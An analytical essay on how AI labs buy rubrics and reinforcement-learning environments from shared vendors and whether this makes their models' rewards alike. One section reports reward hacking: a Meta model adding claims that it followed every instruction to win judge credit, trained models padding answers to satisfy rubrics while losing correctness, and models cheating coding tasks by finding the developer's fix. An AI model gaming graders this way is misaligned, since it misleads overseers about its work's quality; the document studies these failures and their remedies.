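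Experts disagree more when they apply the criteria to real answers. On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts each marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the criteria. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Marks from OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 matched the experts' marks about as closely as the experts' marks matched each other. The two bankers in Dücker and colleagues' study rarely disagreed, but some of their criteria concerned only fonts and layout.

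Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas examined. Each case paired one answer with one criterion. This is a lot of disagreement given that physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, since two graders who each marked "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree only about 35% of the time.

If those disagreements arose because some physicians were consistently strict, a vendor that hired strict ones would push every customer's model the same way. Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign of consistent strictness. A physician's general leniency explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, and the medical specialty of the question, the wording of the criterion and the length of the answer did little to explain the disagreements. Missing context in the conversation raised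 the odds of disagreement by about two and a half times but accounted for only around 3% of the variation.

So swapping one group of physicians for another might change many individual verdicts without making the grading noticeably stricter. This is limited evidence against a strong vendor effect at the grading stage, because all these physicians worked on one OpenAI project, and the large unexplained part could still reflect preferences that show up only in certain kinds of case. The figures also cover only grading with a finished rubric. Two physicians writing their own rubrics for the same conversation would have many more chances to differ, because each would decide what to include and how much weight to give it.

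### A hundred examples from a few experts

A rubric can let a judge model apply a small amount of expert work to many answers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find better documents. They started from about 100 examples. Experts graded sample rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria: keeping the user's intent (35% of the weight), keeping important names and figures (25%), being specific (25%) and being well formed (15%). A judge model then scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

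A reward is "dense" if it distinguishes degrees of quality instead of just success and failure. Fewer groups of attempts then end in a tie. With a reward of 1 for finding the right document and 0 for missing it, 6.5% of groups of eight rewrites contained any difference in score. The full reward, which combined the experts' rubric with a graded measure of search results, raised that share to as much as 44.6%.

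Most of that increase came from the graded search measure, which reached 41.4% without the experts. But with the search measure alone, the right document appeared among the top three for 71.94% of questions, barely more than the 71.91% when the model left the question unchanged. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is relative to the right-or-wrong reward, which had made search worse than no rewriting. The gain of about 2 points over the original question is therefore the more useful figure.

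The results hardly changed when the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the total reward. The researchers didn't vary the weights of the four criteria, though, so it's unclear whether another group of experts would have produced a different model. Bansal and colleagues warn that any blind spot in a small panel's judgement can spread through training into the documents that users see.

### When a model writes the rubric

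Models can also write rubrics, which makes them a cheap alternative to the vendors' experts. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o and o3-mini write the rubrics for their main experiments from reference answers. Separately, they compared human and model-written rubrics by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The model trained with physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%, and the one trained with o3-mini's scored 35.9%.

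The physicians' rubrics even had an advantage, because they came from the same project as the rubrics in the final test. But o3-mini could read a reference answer for each prompt, and when a model wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score fell to 32.0%. At least part of the expertise had therefore reached o3-mini through those answers. A lab that stopped buying rubrics could still need experts to write or check the answers that a model turns into criteria.

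Labs can also end up with similar rewards if they use the same model to write their rubrics, even if they have never shared a vendor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Huawei researchers have several leading models each propose criteria, which are then merged into one checklist. This should reduce the influence of any single model's tendencies, but not of tendencies the models share.

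### Satisfying the rubric without doing better work

A rubric is an imperfect measure of good work, so training can raise a model's score without improving its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Meta's model, for example, learned early on to add remarks saying that its answers followed every instruction, which led the judge to give it credit.

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways it can happen. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the judge's decisions.

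The researchers measured how often all three checkers rejected the credit for criteria on which the model had just begun to earn it. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model with the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model with the strong judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their experiments a year earlier, which is another reason to be cautious about their HealthBench gain.

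The two judges made very similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, only implied what it required, or gave a related idea instead of the right one. Labs that use different judges might therefore train their models to exploit the same weaknesses. But both judges came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't show whether another company's judge would make the same kinds of mistakes.

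A better judge did not solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. After medical training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness, nearly three points lower for conciseness, and almost one point lower for factual correctness.

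The likely cause is that a rubric's author can more easily list what an answer should contain than everything that could go wrong with it. In a sample of the training rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for inclusion, up from 27.6%, and slightly fewer of the others. Models wrote these rubrics, but physicians' rubrics also favor inclusion. In HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is for including something. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one training run for each setting, and their evidence on the cause is a correlation.

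If the explanation is right, two labs with separate vendors could both end up with models that give longer answers full of claims and caveats, simply because both labs used checklists.

### Remedies, and whose judgement they leave in

The simplest remedy is to add criteria against known tricks, though this doesn't address tricks nobody has noticed. Meta added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer be complete and contain no odd material, such as long self-praise. It reported that this stopped the behaviour.

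Other methods change how the criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that under a weighted sum, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. It tries grouping criteria so that an answer gets credit only if it meets the whole group. Yu and colleagues give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, however well it does on the rest. They also replace the judge's opinion with a mechanical check wherever they can, for example when a criterion asks for a particular time or number. On tasks with images, this raised the average score on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only the final answer.

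A gate would give the author of the lease rubric more power over the scores. If the first lawyer marks the break clause as essential, answer B drops from 0.5 to 0. If the second lawyer marks plain language as essential, answer A scores 0.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) has roughly the opposite effect. It leaves out random criteria at each training step to keep the model from learning to satisfy one fixed list. With the first lawyer's weights, answer A normally scores higher. At a step without the break clause criterion, A would earn 2 points and B would earn 5, so training would briefly favour B. Over many steps, the lawyer's ranking would still have the most influence, but less than it would if every step used the full list.

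Labs can also edit the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in model-written rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to keep the original requirements. Two labs that used MetaRubric on the same purchased rubric could end up with different rubrics, because their models would make different mistakes.

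## June 2025 to January 2026: labs leave Scale AI and environment startups multiply

On June 12, 2025, Meta announced it was paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which valued Scale at more than $29 billion (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept his seat on Scale's board. Scale said it would remain independent, and Meta's stake came without voting rights (Axios, 2025, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*). Even so, Scale's other customers would now be sending their training data to a company nearly half owned by one of their main rivals.

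### Which labs left, and what they feared

Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with the company in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Within days of the news of the Meta deal, Google was talking to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave.

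OpenAI had begun to leave earlier. Its finance chief said just after the deal that it would keep working with Scale, but a spokesperson soon confirmed that it was phasing the work out. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had concluded over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide. The Meta deal therefore explains Google's exit better than OpenAI's, although Google had also been spreading its orders among more vendors for over a year.

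Labs that competed with Meta worried that it could learn their research priorities and plans through Scale. Reuters reported that customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products so that its workers could produce the right training data. Even the subject of an order can reveal a lab's plans, since a lab that suddenly asks for thousands of tax returns is probably preparing a model to do accounting. Such worries give labs a reason to pay for exclusive products or build their own, and both make shared rewards less likely.

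Several vendors gained business as labs left Scale. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had tripled overnight, and Labelbox's chief executive expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. OpenAI was relying more on Mercor, according to a person who spoke to Metz. Mercor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Investors offered to fund AI data startup Mercor at $10B valuation* (2025). That figure includes the large share Mercor pays to its experts, and former Scale customers may account for only part of the growth.

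Turing's chief executive, Jonathan Siddharth, said that labs now considered a vendor's neutrality essential. A neutral vendor, in this sense, is one that no AI lab partly owns, so it can serve all of them. Turing's home page now advertises that the company works with nine out of nine frontier labs. The labs that left Scale thus largely replaced one shared vendor with several other shared vendors, which probably weakened the influence any single vendor could have on all of them.

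### A billion dollars for simulated workplaces

Meanwhile, labs were beginning to buy reinforcement-learning environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Even the full amount would be small next to the cost of computing. The two also cite a projection that OpenAI alone would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

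A few months earlier, the founders of Mechanize, a startup that builds environments for software engineering, had made the case for them in *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They argued that reinforcement learning made models very good at narrow tasks but that the skills didn't carry over well to other work. They blamed the training environments, which they compared to learning software engineering with no internet access, a version of Slack that can't search, and at most two colleagues. They thought richer and more varied environments would produce more general skills, much as larger collections of text had for language models. Mechanize sells environments to the leading labs, so it had an interest in this argument, but the labs' spending suggests that they found it plausible.

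By January 2026, more than 35 companies had sprung up to sell environments, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most had fewer than 20 employees. Some specialised in copies of websites, others in copies of workplace software. The Information reported that labs used such copies to teach models to use Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records. Annualised revenue at Fleet, one of the startups that makes these copies, rose from $1 million late in one year to more than $60 million during the next, a person with knowledge of its funding talks told The Information. Fleet calculates this figure by multiplying one quarter's revenue by four, so a single big contract can raise it a great deal.

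Vendors that had supplied experts also began building environments. Surge built the computer-parts shop described earlier to train and evaluate leading models, according to *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026). In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) then used 150 tasks in a Surge shop environment to identify which skills models lacked, from tool use to common sense. Handshake made tasks for junior bankers. Turing sells working copies of Jira, Salesforce and Zendesk. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor describes adding simulated apps to its work for all the frontier labs. Scale AI says that nearly half of its new data-training projects now involve environments.

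These firms had an advantage over the startups because they already had large pools of experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing these firms offer is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a big project faster than a lab could hire for it. Any habits those experts carry between customers can now shape a simulated office as well as the grading of written answers.

### What arrives when a lab buys a coding task

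Suppose a calendar program had a bug that put meetings an hour late when the clocks changed, and a developer fixed it and added tests for the fix. To turn this into a training task, a vendor packages the program as it was just before the fix, with the software needed to run it. The package is usually a container, which works the same way on any machine, so a lab can start thousands of copies at once. The prompt describes the bug, and the grader runs the developer's tests once the model has finished.

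The grader checks that the tests that failed because of the bug now pass, and that the tests that passed before still do. The second check keeps the model from fixing the clock-change bug by breaking something else, such as recurring meetings.

Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that makes such tasks automatically. It starts with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs and keeps those that the programs' developers accepted and that describe the problem well and include tests. A language model works out how to install each program. The pipeline then runs the tests with and without the developer's fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails without the fix and every such test passes with it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, or about one in twenty of the proposed changes. Vendors and labs can make more tasks by planting bugs in working code, for instance by swapping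 the two branches of an "if" statement. Kourabi and Patel expect that labs combine both methods on private code, and believe that buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their code.

A model can cheat on a task like this by searching the web for the developer's fix, or by finding it in the program's own history if the vendor forgot to remove later versions. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees considered preventing such cheating the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to get right.

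Shared vendors probably add little to what labs' coding rewards have in common, since labs that buy entirely different bugs from different vendors still reward code that passes its tests. Vendors could matter more for qualities the tests don't measure. A researcher at a newer lab told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the tests, and some make better design trade-offs than others. A vendor that added a rubric for readable code would have to decide what "readable" means, and its customers' models might then learn that vendor's preferences.

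### What arrives when a lab buys a copied office

A copied office application takes more work to build and leaves more decisions to the vendor. Turing's *Building Production-Ready RL Gyms for Commercial Agent Workflows Across 4 Platforms* describes one package for an unnamed client, with copies of four sales programs: LinkedIn Sales Navigator for finding customers, HubSpot for keeping their records, Outreach for emailing them, and Calendly for booking meetings. Turing filled each copy with invented but realistic data, so the model starts with work already under way.

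The package has more than 100 workflows, each with a business goal, a prompt, a sequence of steps and checks for those steps. More than 50 involve all four programs. A prompt might ask the model to find the right person at a company, record their details, send an introductory email and book a call. The grader then queries the stored data in all four copies, so the model gets no credit for writing that it booked a call if the call isn't in Calendly. Turing's *Agentic Environments* applies the same principle to copied websites, where the grader checks the state of the site rather than the model's account of what it did.

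Fixed answers are another weakness, because a model that trains on the same shop many times can memorise them. For a second client, Turing built a food-delivery site with more than 600 restaurants and a retail site with thousands of products. Turing's *Building Production-Grade Web Environments for Computer-Use Agent RL Training* describes graders that calculate the right answer from the site's current prices and stock, so the correct order changes if a different rice becomes the cheapest. Turing aimed to make half of the roughly 500 tasks hard, meaning that a leading agent completed them in fewer than two of ten attempts.

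These packages include choices that another designer might have made differently. The sales workflows specify the steps a good salesperson takes, and a model may lose credit for skipping a step that Turing considered necessary, even if it gets the same result. The client had some say in these choices because it supplied real examples of how people used the programs. But Turing calls the copied platforms "non-exclusive", which presumably leaves it free to use them for other customers. Two labs could then train on the same copy of HubSpot, with the same buttons and records, but with different tasks and possibly different rewards.

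Quality also varies widely. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that most people just have a model write a "buggy website which isn't useful". Training on a buggy copy could teach a model habits that work only in that copy. If two labs bought it, their models would then share a flaw, which would be easier to trace to the vendor than a shared strength.

### The price of keeping a rival out

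Barber and Denain gathered most of the public information about prices. They interviewed 18 people, nine in conversation and nine in writing. All were anonymous, and some of the prices have only one source.

| What a lab buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 for complex software work |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex program such as Slack | About $300,000 |
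| A contract | Often hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The price of a task makes more sense next to the cost of training on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model would soon write about 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each attempt, that a lab would run 64 attempts, and that a million tokens were worth $15. One training run on one task would then cost

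$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

and five runs would cost $2,400. At that price, they argue, a lab that saved money with a $100 task would be wasting computing power on poor material. They took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own account of that model gives 16, which would cut the total to $600. The argument survives the smaller figure, though it then justifies hundreds of dollars per task more easily than thousands.

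According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has paid once for each of hundreds of copied websites, which it can reuse to train later models. It also keeps records of its models' attempts and uses them in other stages of training. If two labs did buy the same environment, it could therefore influence several generations of their models.

Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale brings in roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor would therefore need four or five non-exclusive buyers to earn as much from a task. Kourabi and Patel estimate that most environment startups concentrate on one to three customers. A startup with three customers would earn more by selling a task exclusively to one of them than by selling it to all three, if that lab would pay the premium.

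The lab would be paying an extra $3,000 or $4,000 just to keep the task from its rivals. This could be worthwhile for a task that reveals the lab's plans or teaches a rare skill, but it is harder to justify for another copy of a food-delivery site. If labs and vendors follow these incentives, sharing should be more common among ordinary products.

The same premium may also suggest that sharing is common. A vendor that sets its exclusive price to make up for lost sales would charge four or five times as much only if it expected four or five buyers. But it might instead charge whatever a secretive lab is willing to pay. We can't tell from the premium how many products more than one lab has trained on without knowing what share of sales is exclusive.

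### How three labs bought, in one analyst's estimate

Kourabi and Patel give the most detailed account of how individual labs buy. Much of it is their own estimate, often marked with "we believe" or "we think". Their figures don't always match other reports. For example, they put Scale's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, while Reuters reported $870 million.

They estimate that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new startup's first customer, and they think it wants many competing suppliers to push prices down. It offers these startups exclusive contracts and sometimes advice on building environments. Because so many vendors are hard to manage, it requires them, in most domains, to use particular software frameworks for the simulated settings.

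They believe OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. Google DeepMind leaves much of the buying to researchers on separate teams, who have mainly wanted environments for coding, machine learning and operating a computer. The Information, which talked to researchers, reports something partly similar. It says Anthropic has tried many startups, while OpenAI has a central data team that manages its vendors. At some labs, individual researchers arrange their own contracts.

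Kourabi and Patel report that most of the startups keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Their report is the best evidence from the period against wide sharing of environments. They contrast this with the earlier stage of training, when every lab could learn from much the same internet. If they are right, bought environments could make models less alike, since each lab would be adding material its rivals lacked.

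The estimate applies less well to the large expert vendors. Kourabi and Patel say that firms such as Mercor, Handshake and Surge get most of their revenue from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because these firms serve competing labs, the labs could share a convention even if their contracts were exclusive.

Conventions could also spread through the startups. If Anthropic teaches a new vendor how to build a good environment, that vendor may use the same approach when it later works for OpenAI. Nobody has traced a case of this, and Anthropic's advice may be about technical matters, such as how to reset a simulation, that don't affect which answers earn a reward.

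### Labs build their own

Labs were also reducing their dependence on vendors. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters just after the Meta deal that many labs wanted to hire their own data labellers to keep their data secure. A founder later told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" of environments. Labs that build their own environments avoid paying a vendor's profit margin, keep their priorities private and can use their own expertise, especially in AI research.

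According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI was building an in-house human data team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. It already processed contractors' work through its own platform, Feather. xAI had employed tutors from the start and was hiring more. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need a vendor's imitation of them. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Microsoft built synthetic applications in-house to train agents, paying particular attention to the kinds of interaction at which an agent fails.

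An environment that targets one model's failures is likely to suit that model better than a rival's. Companies with their own users can tailor their training further. Cursor, for example, can turn what people do in its coding tool into training tasks that no vendor could sell to anyone else.

Labs that build their own environments may still train on similar rewards. NVIDIA built an environment for financial research in which a model searches company filings and submits an answer with supporting evidence. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that NVIDIA designed it to improve the abilities measured by a public test, the Finance Agent benchmark from Vals.ai. Another lab that aimed at the same test could end up rewarding similar work, even if the two labs shared no vendor. Labs that build environments in-house may also hire people who used to write tasks for Mercor or Surge, and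 those people would bring their habits.

### The open alternative

In August 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, announced a public library where anyone can publish an environment or train on one. The company warned in *Environments Hub* (2025) that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and went only to a few large labs.

The library grew quickly, partly because Prime Intellect paid for contributions. Beginners could earn $100 to $500 for an environment and experienced builders $1,000 to more than $5,000, according to Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025). By late October 2025, Prime Intellect had gathered more than 400 environments and tests but had reviewed only a little over 80. Many of the paid assignments were to rebuild well-known benchmarks, so the library's users may end up working towards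 goals that other labs were already pursuing.

Others opened similar collections. Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face launched one that October (Hugging Face, *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together*, 2025). NVIDIA released NeMo Gym, which supplies environments for its Nemotron models (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *CUA-Gym*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, offers 32,122 tasks for operating a computer across 110 environments. The researchers include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, but Qwen's competitors can use the tasks too.

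Unlike environments sold under exclusive contracts, those in open collections are free for any developer to use. Some developers publish their training recipes, so outsiders can check which environments they used. These recipes need careful reading, because a developer can use a collection's software without training on its tasks.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives a fairly detailed training recipe. NVIDIA trained the model in 21 environments with 37 datasets, and released most of the environments in NeMo Gym. It also used Reasoning Gym, an open collection of reasoning puzzles by other researchers, so some of the tasks and graders came from an outside group. Reasoning Gym would count as shared only if a second developer also trained on it, and NVIDIA's recipe doesn't show whether one did.

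Prime Intellect trained its own model, INTELLECT-3, with environments from the Environments Hub and released all of them, so other developers can now use the same tasks (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). But the team started from GLM-4.5-Air, a base model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. If INTELLECT-3 resembled Z.ai's own models, the shared base model could be the reason. The training system also dropped attempts at problems that the model always or never solved, so another developer's model could train on the same environments and still learn from a different set of problems.

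Citations are weaker evidence than training recipes, because a team may cite a tool after borrowing some code or comparing results. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another developer's model, cites NeMo Gym and NVIDIA's post-training data. This connects the two developers, but showing that they trained on the same item would require matching the training sets in their recipes.

Several developers have probably trained models on some of the same sets, since good maths and coding problems are free to download and expensive to replace. That would be the clearest kind of sharing, but it might do little to make the models' preferences alike, since competent graders agree on such answers anyway. An open rubric for legal memos or sales emails would be a more interesting case, because whoever wrote it would have had to choose between qualities that competent people value differently.

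## 2026: rubrics and environments sold to more than one lab

Labs rarely publish how they train on the material they buy, so the evidence comes from a data theft, company finances, sales pages and anonymous sources. Such evidence can show that two labs use the same vendor, that they buy the same type of product from it (such as coding environments), or that they bought an identical product. A great deal of evidence came out during 2026 that labs share vendors, but much less that they buy identical products.

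### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026 Mercor disclosed that it had been affected by an attack through LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models. Mercor held material for several competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. TechCrunch saw a sample of the allegedly stolen data. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* says the sample included videos that seemed to show Mercor's workers talking with its AI systems, and material referring to Slack messages. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), puts the whole leak at four terabytes.

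Meta paused all work with Mercor while it investigated the breach. It was probably worried that its data would reach competitors, as labs had been when they left Scale a year earlier, though this time the risk came from theft rather than a competitor's stake in the vendor. *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argues that the breach could weaken the advantage labs get from specialised data their rivals don't have.

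Futurism wrote that the thieves had very likely obtained sensitive information about Mercor's customers. But the sample described in the press contained no identifiable rubric, task or environment, and nobody has publicly matched one lab's material in the stolen files with another's. So although the breach is good evidence that competing labs used the same vendor, it provides no evidence that they received the same product.

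Workers and applicants then filed at least seven class actions within two weeks, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Most of the complaints concern personal data, but the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained customers' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor called the accusations speculative and promised to fight them in court. Even if the allegation about training is true, the other companies might not be AI labs. Mercor hires bankers, doctors and journalists, some of whom could have brought documents from their employers.

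Futurism also reports that Mercor does not tell its experts whose model they are training. A lawyer who doesn't know which lab the work is for can't adjust to that lab's reputation or style, and may well bring the same habits to a rival's project the next month.

### How much of the market a few vendors hold

Mercor took in about $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that ($559 million) came from companies that develop AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays these figures from a financial document that The Information reported on in July. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as Mercor's main customers, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Meta had still not resumed its work with Mercor.

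Mercor's customer list shows beyond reasonable doubt that leading labs share a vendor, and its revenue is too high for a marginal supplier that each lab tried only once. But the customer list and revenue figure don't show what each lab bought.

On July 9 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs reinforcement-learning environments. If one lab had used Mercor and another Deeptune, the takeover would give them a common vendor without either signing a new contract. Mercor could then apply its quality checks to Deeptune's products as well as its own.

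Mercor expects to depend less on AI labs. In its fundraising documents, it lists financial firms such as Citi and Ramp as customers and forecasts that model developers will bring in less than a third of revenue by 2030. That forecast needs some caution, because investors worry about companies with only a handful of customers and Mercor was trying to raise money. Nieva (2026), in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd*, reported that it was seeking $500 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

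*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites "one industry count" in which four American firms hold more than 75% of the whole market. Dagher doesn't say who did the count, which four firms they are, or whether the market includes ordinary labelling as well as environments. The figure is plausible given how large Surge and Mercor have become, but the missing details make it weak evidence.

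Even if it's right, it implies less overlap than it seems to. Suppose the four firms have equal shares of about 19% each, many small vendors divide the rest, and two labs each spread their spending in line with those shares. Pick a dollar at random from each lab's spending. The chance that both dollars went to the same vendor is about

$$4 \times 0.1875^2 \approx 0.14$$

or one in seven. If one of the four had half the market and the other three split the remaining 25%, the chance would be about 27%. So the labs would almost certainly have vendors in common, while most pairs of purchases would still come from different vendors.

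Dagher argues that labs find it hard to leave the big vendors because years of filling orders and handling complaints have taught the vendors how to manage experts and check their work. For one recent set of tests, Mercor brought together 256 professionals who averaged nearly 13 years of experience. They spent five to ten days building simulated firms with internal files and working software. A lab could recruit bankers for a similar project, but it would have to learn how to organise them.

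Vendors could plausibly spread a shared convention through the same know-how. If Mercor has found that a certain kind of criterion leads to fewer disputes, it has good reason to use that kind for all its customers. Handshake now employs about 800 experts full-time, according to 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), and permanent staff are more likely than freelancers to absorb a vendor's way of working. Vendors also rely on AI models to generate data and judge attempts. Dagher reports that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens than on its employees. Some of what Mercor's customers have in common may therefore come from the models Mercor uses.

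### Products made to be sold twice

Some vendors advertise products for more than one buyer. Scale AI now offers a catalogue of finished training sets and environments, and promises delivery within weeks instead of quarters (*Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*). The catalogue includes coding tasks with automatic tests, recordings of professionals using office software, a simulated company, and tool-use tasks that each take 50 to 100 steps.

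Sharing the coding tasks probably makes labs' rewards only slightly more alike, but other entries involve more judgement. A set called Human-in-Loop teaches agents to notice missing or conflicting information and ask about it before acting. Suppose a user tells an agent to book "the usual hotel" and the records show two. An agent trained on this set would presumably earn its reward by asking which one. Another designer might prefer an agent that books the hotel the user stayed at most recently and mentions that the booking can be changed. If two labs trained on Human-in-Loop, both would be rewarding Scale's view of when an agent should ask, which sensible people disagree about.

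Tau 3 is a set of tasks in which an agent uses software tools to serve a user. Its rubrics grade the agent's steps as well as the outcome, so two labs using it would share some of Scale's views on how to do the job. Another product trains models for freelance work in graphic design, animation, video and other fields, and Scale advertises it as a way to raise scores on its own RLI benchmark. A lab that wants a good score therefore has a reason to train on material from the firm that set the test, although Scale says it keeps the training material separate from the test questions.

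The catalogue is direct evidence that identical products are on sale, but it doesn't list buyers, so it can't show that two labs have trained on the same one. Scale also offers to extend every set with extra tasks, subjects or languages, and a lab that accepted would share only part of its version with other customers.

Vendors have a strong financial reason to make such products. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to experts. Suppose a vendor with similar costs pays experts $200,000 to build an environment and sells it for $300,000, keeping a third of the price. If it sells a second copy for the same amount, it keeps two-thirds of the $600,000 total, because it doesn't have to pay the experts again. Mercor expects its gross margin, which was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. Selling more finished products could be one way to reach those margins,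 though Mercor attributes the increase only to its growth and a changing mix of business.

However, Barber and Denain's interviews showed that a lab may pay several times the ordinary price to keep a product to itself. But ChinaTalk pointed out in a November 2026 investigation that a product loses value as models improve, so a vendor does best to sell it widely before nobody needs it. A task that has become too easy for OpenAI's newest model may still be hard enough to be useful to a lab several months behind. Two labs could therefore train on the same task at different times.

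### American vendors and Chinese labs

The most direct reports of vendors selling identical products to more than one lab concern sales to China. In August 2026 Forbes published an investigation by Anna Tong, based partly on documents about vendors' customers. *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary of it in the magazine's Bosnian edition, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as suppliers to both American labs and large Chinese technology companies, including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance. Some of the contracts covered "off-the-shelf" datasets, which vendors can sell to several customers. Sean Cai, a consultant on AI data, told Forbes that much of the data behind American models' progress also ends up in Chinese labs.

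ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that sell to Chinese labs. It saw data showing that Mercor had sold software engineering environments to Alibaba, and someone at a Chinese lab told ChinaTalk that the lab bought from Mercor. Mercor has said in an interview with Sequoia Capital that it also builds environments for the leading labs. Alibaba and at least some American labs have therefore bought the same type of product from the same vendor. It is not known whether any of them received the same coding tasks.

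ChinaTalk says that Chinese labs have reportedly bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its explanation is plausible. A product that has already worked for OpenAI is a safer purchase, because many environments are faulty and a lab often discovers this only after paying for them and running a model through them. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that models' attempts at tasks take up more than 70% of the time spent on this kind of training, so a faulty environment wastes a lot of computing power as well as money.

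This is the strongest claim of a shared product in this market, but also one of the least documented. ChinaTalk doesn't name a product that both sides bought, and it gives no contract or training recipe for the American side. The off-the-shelf contracts that Forbes reported make the claim more credible because they cover products that vendors can resell, but they don't prove that any vendor did so.

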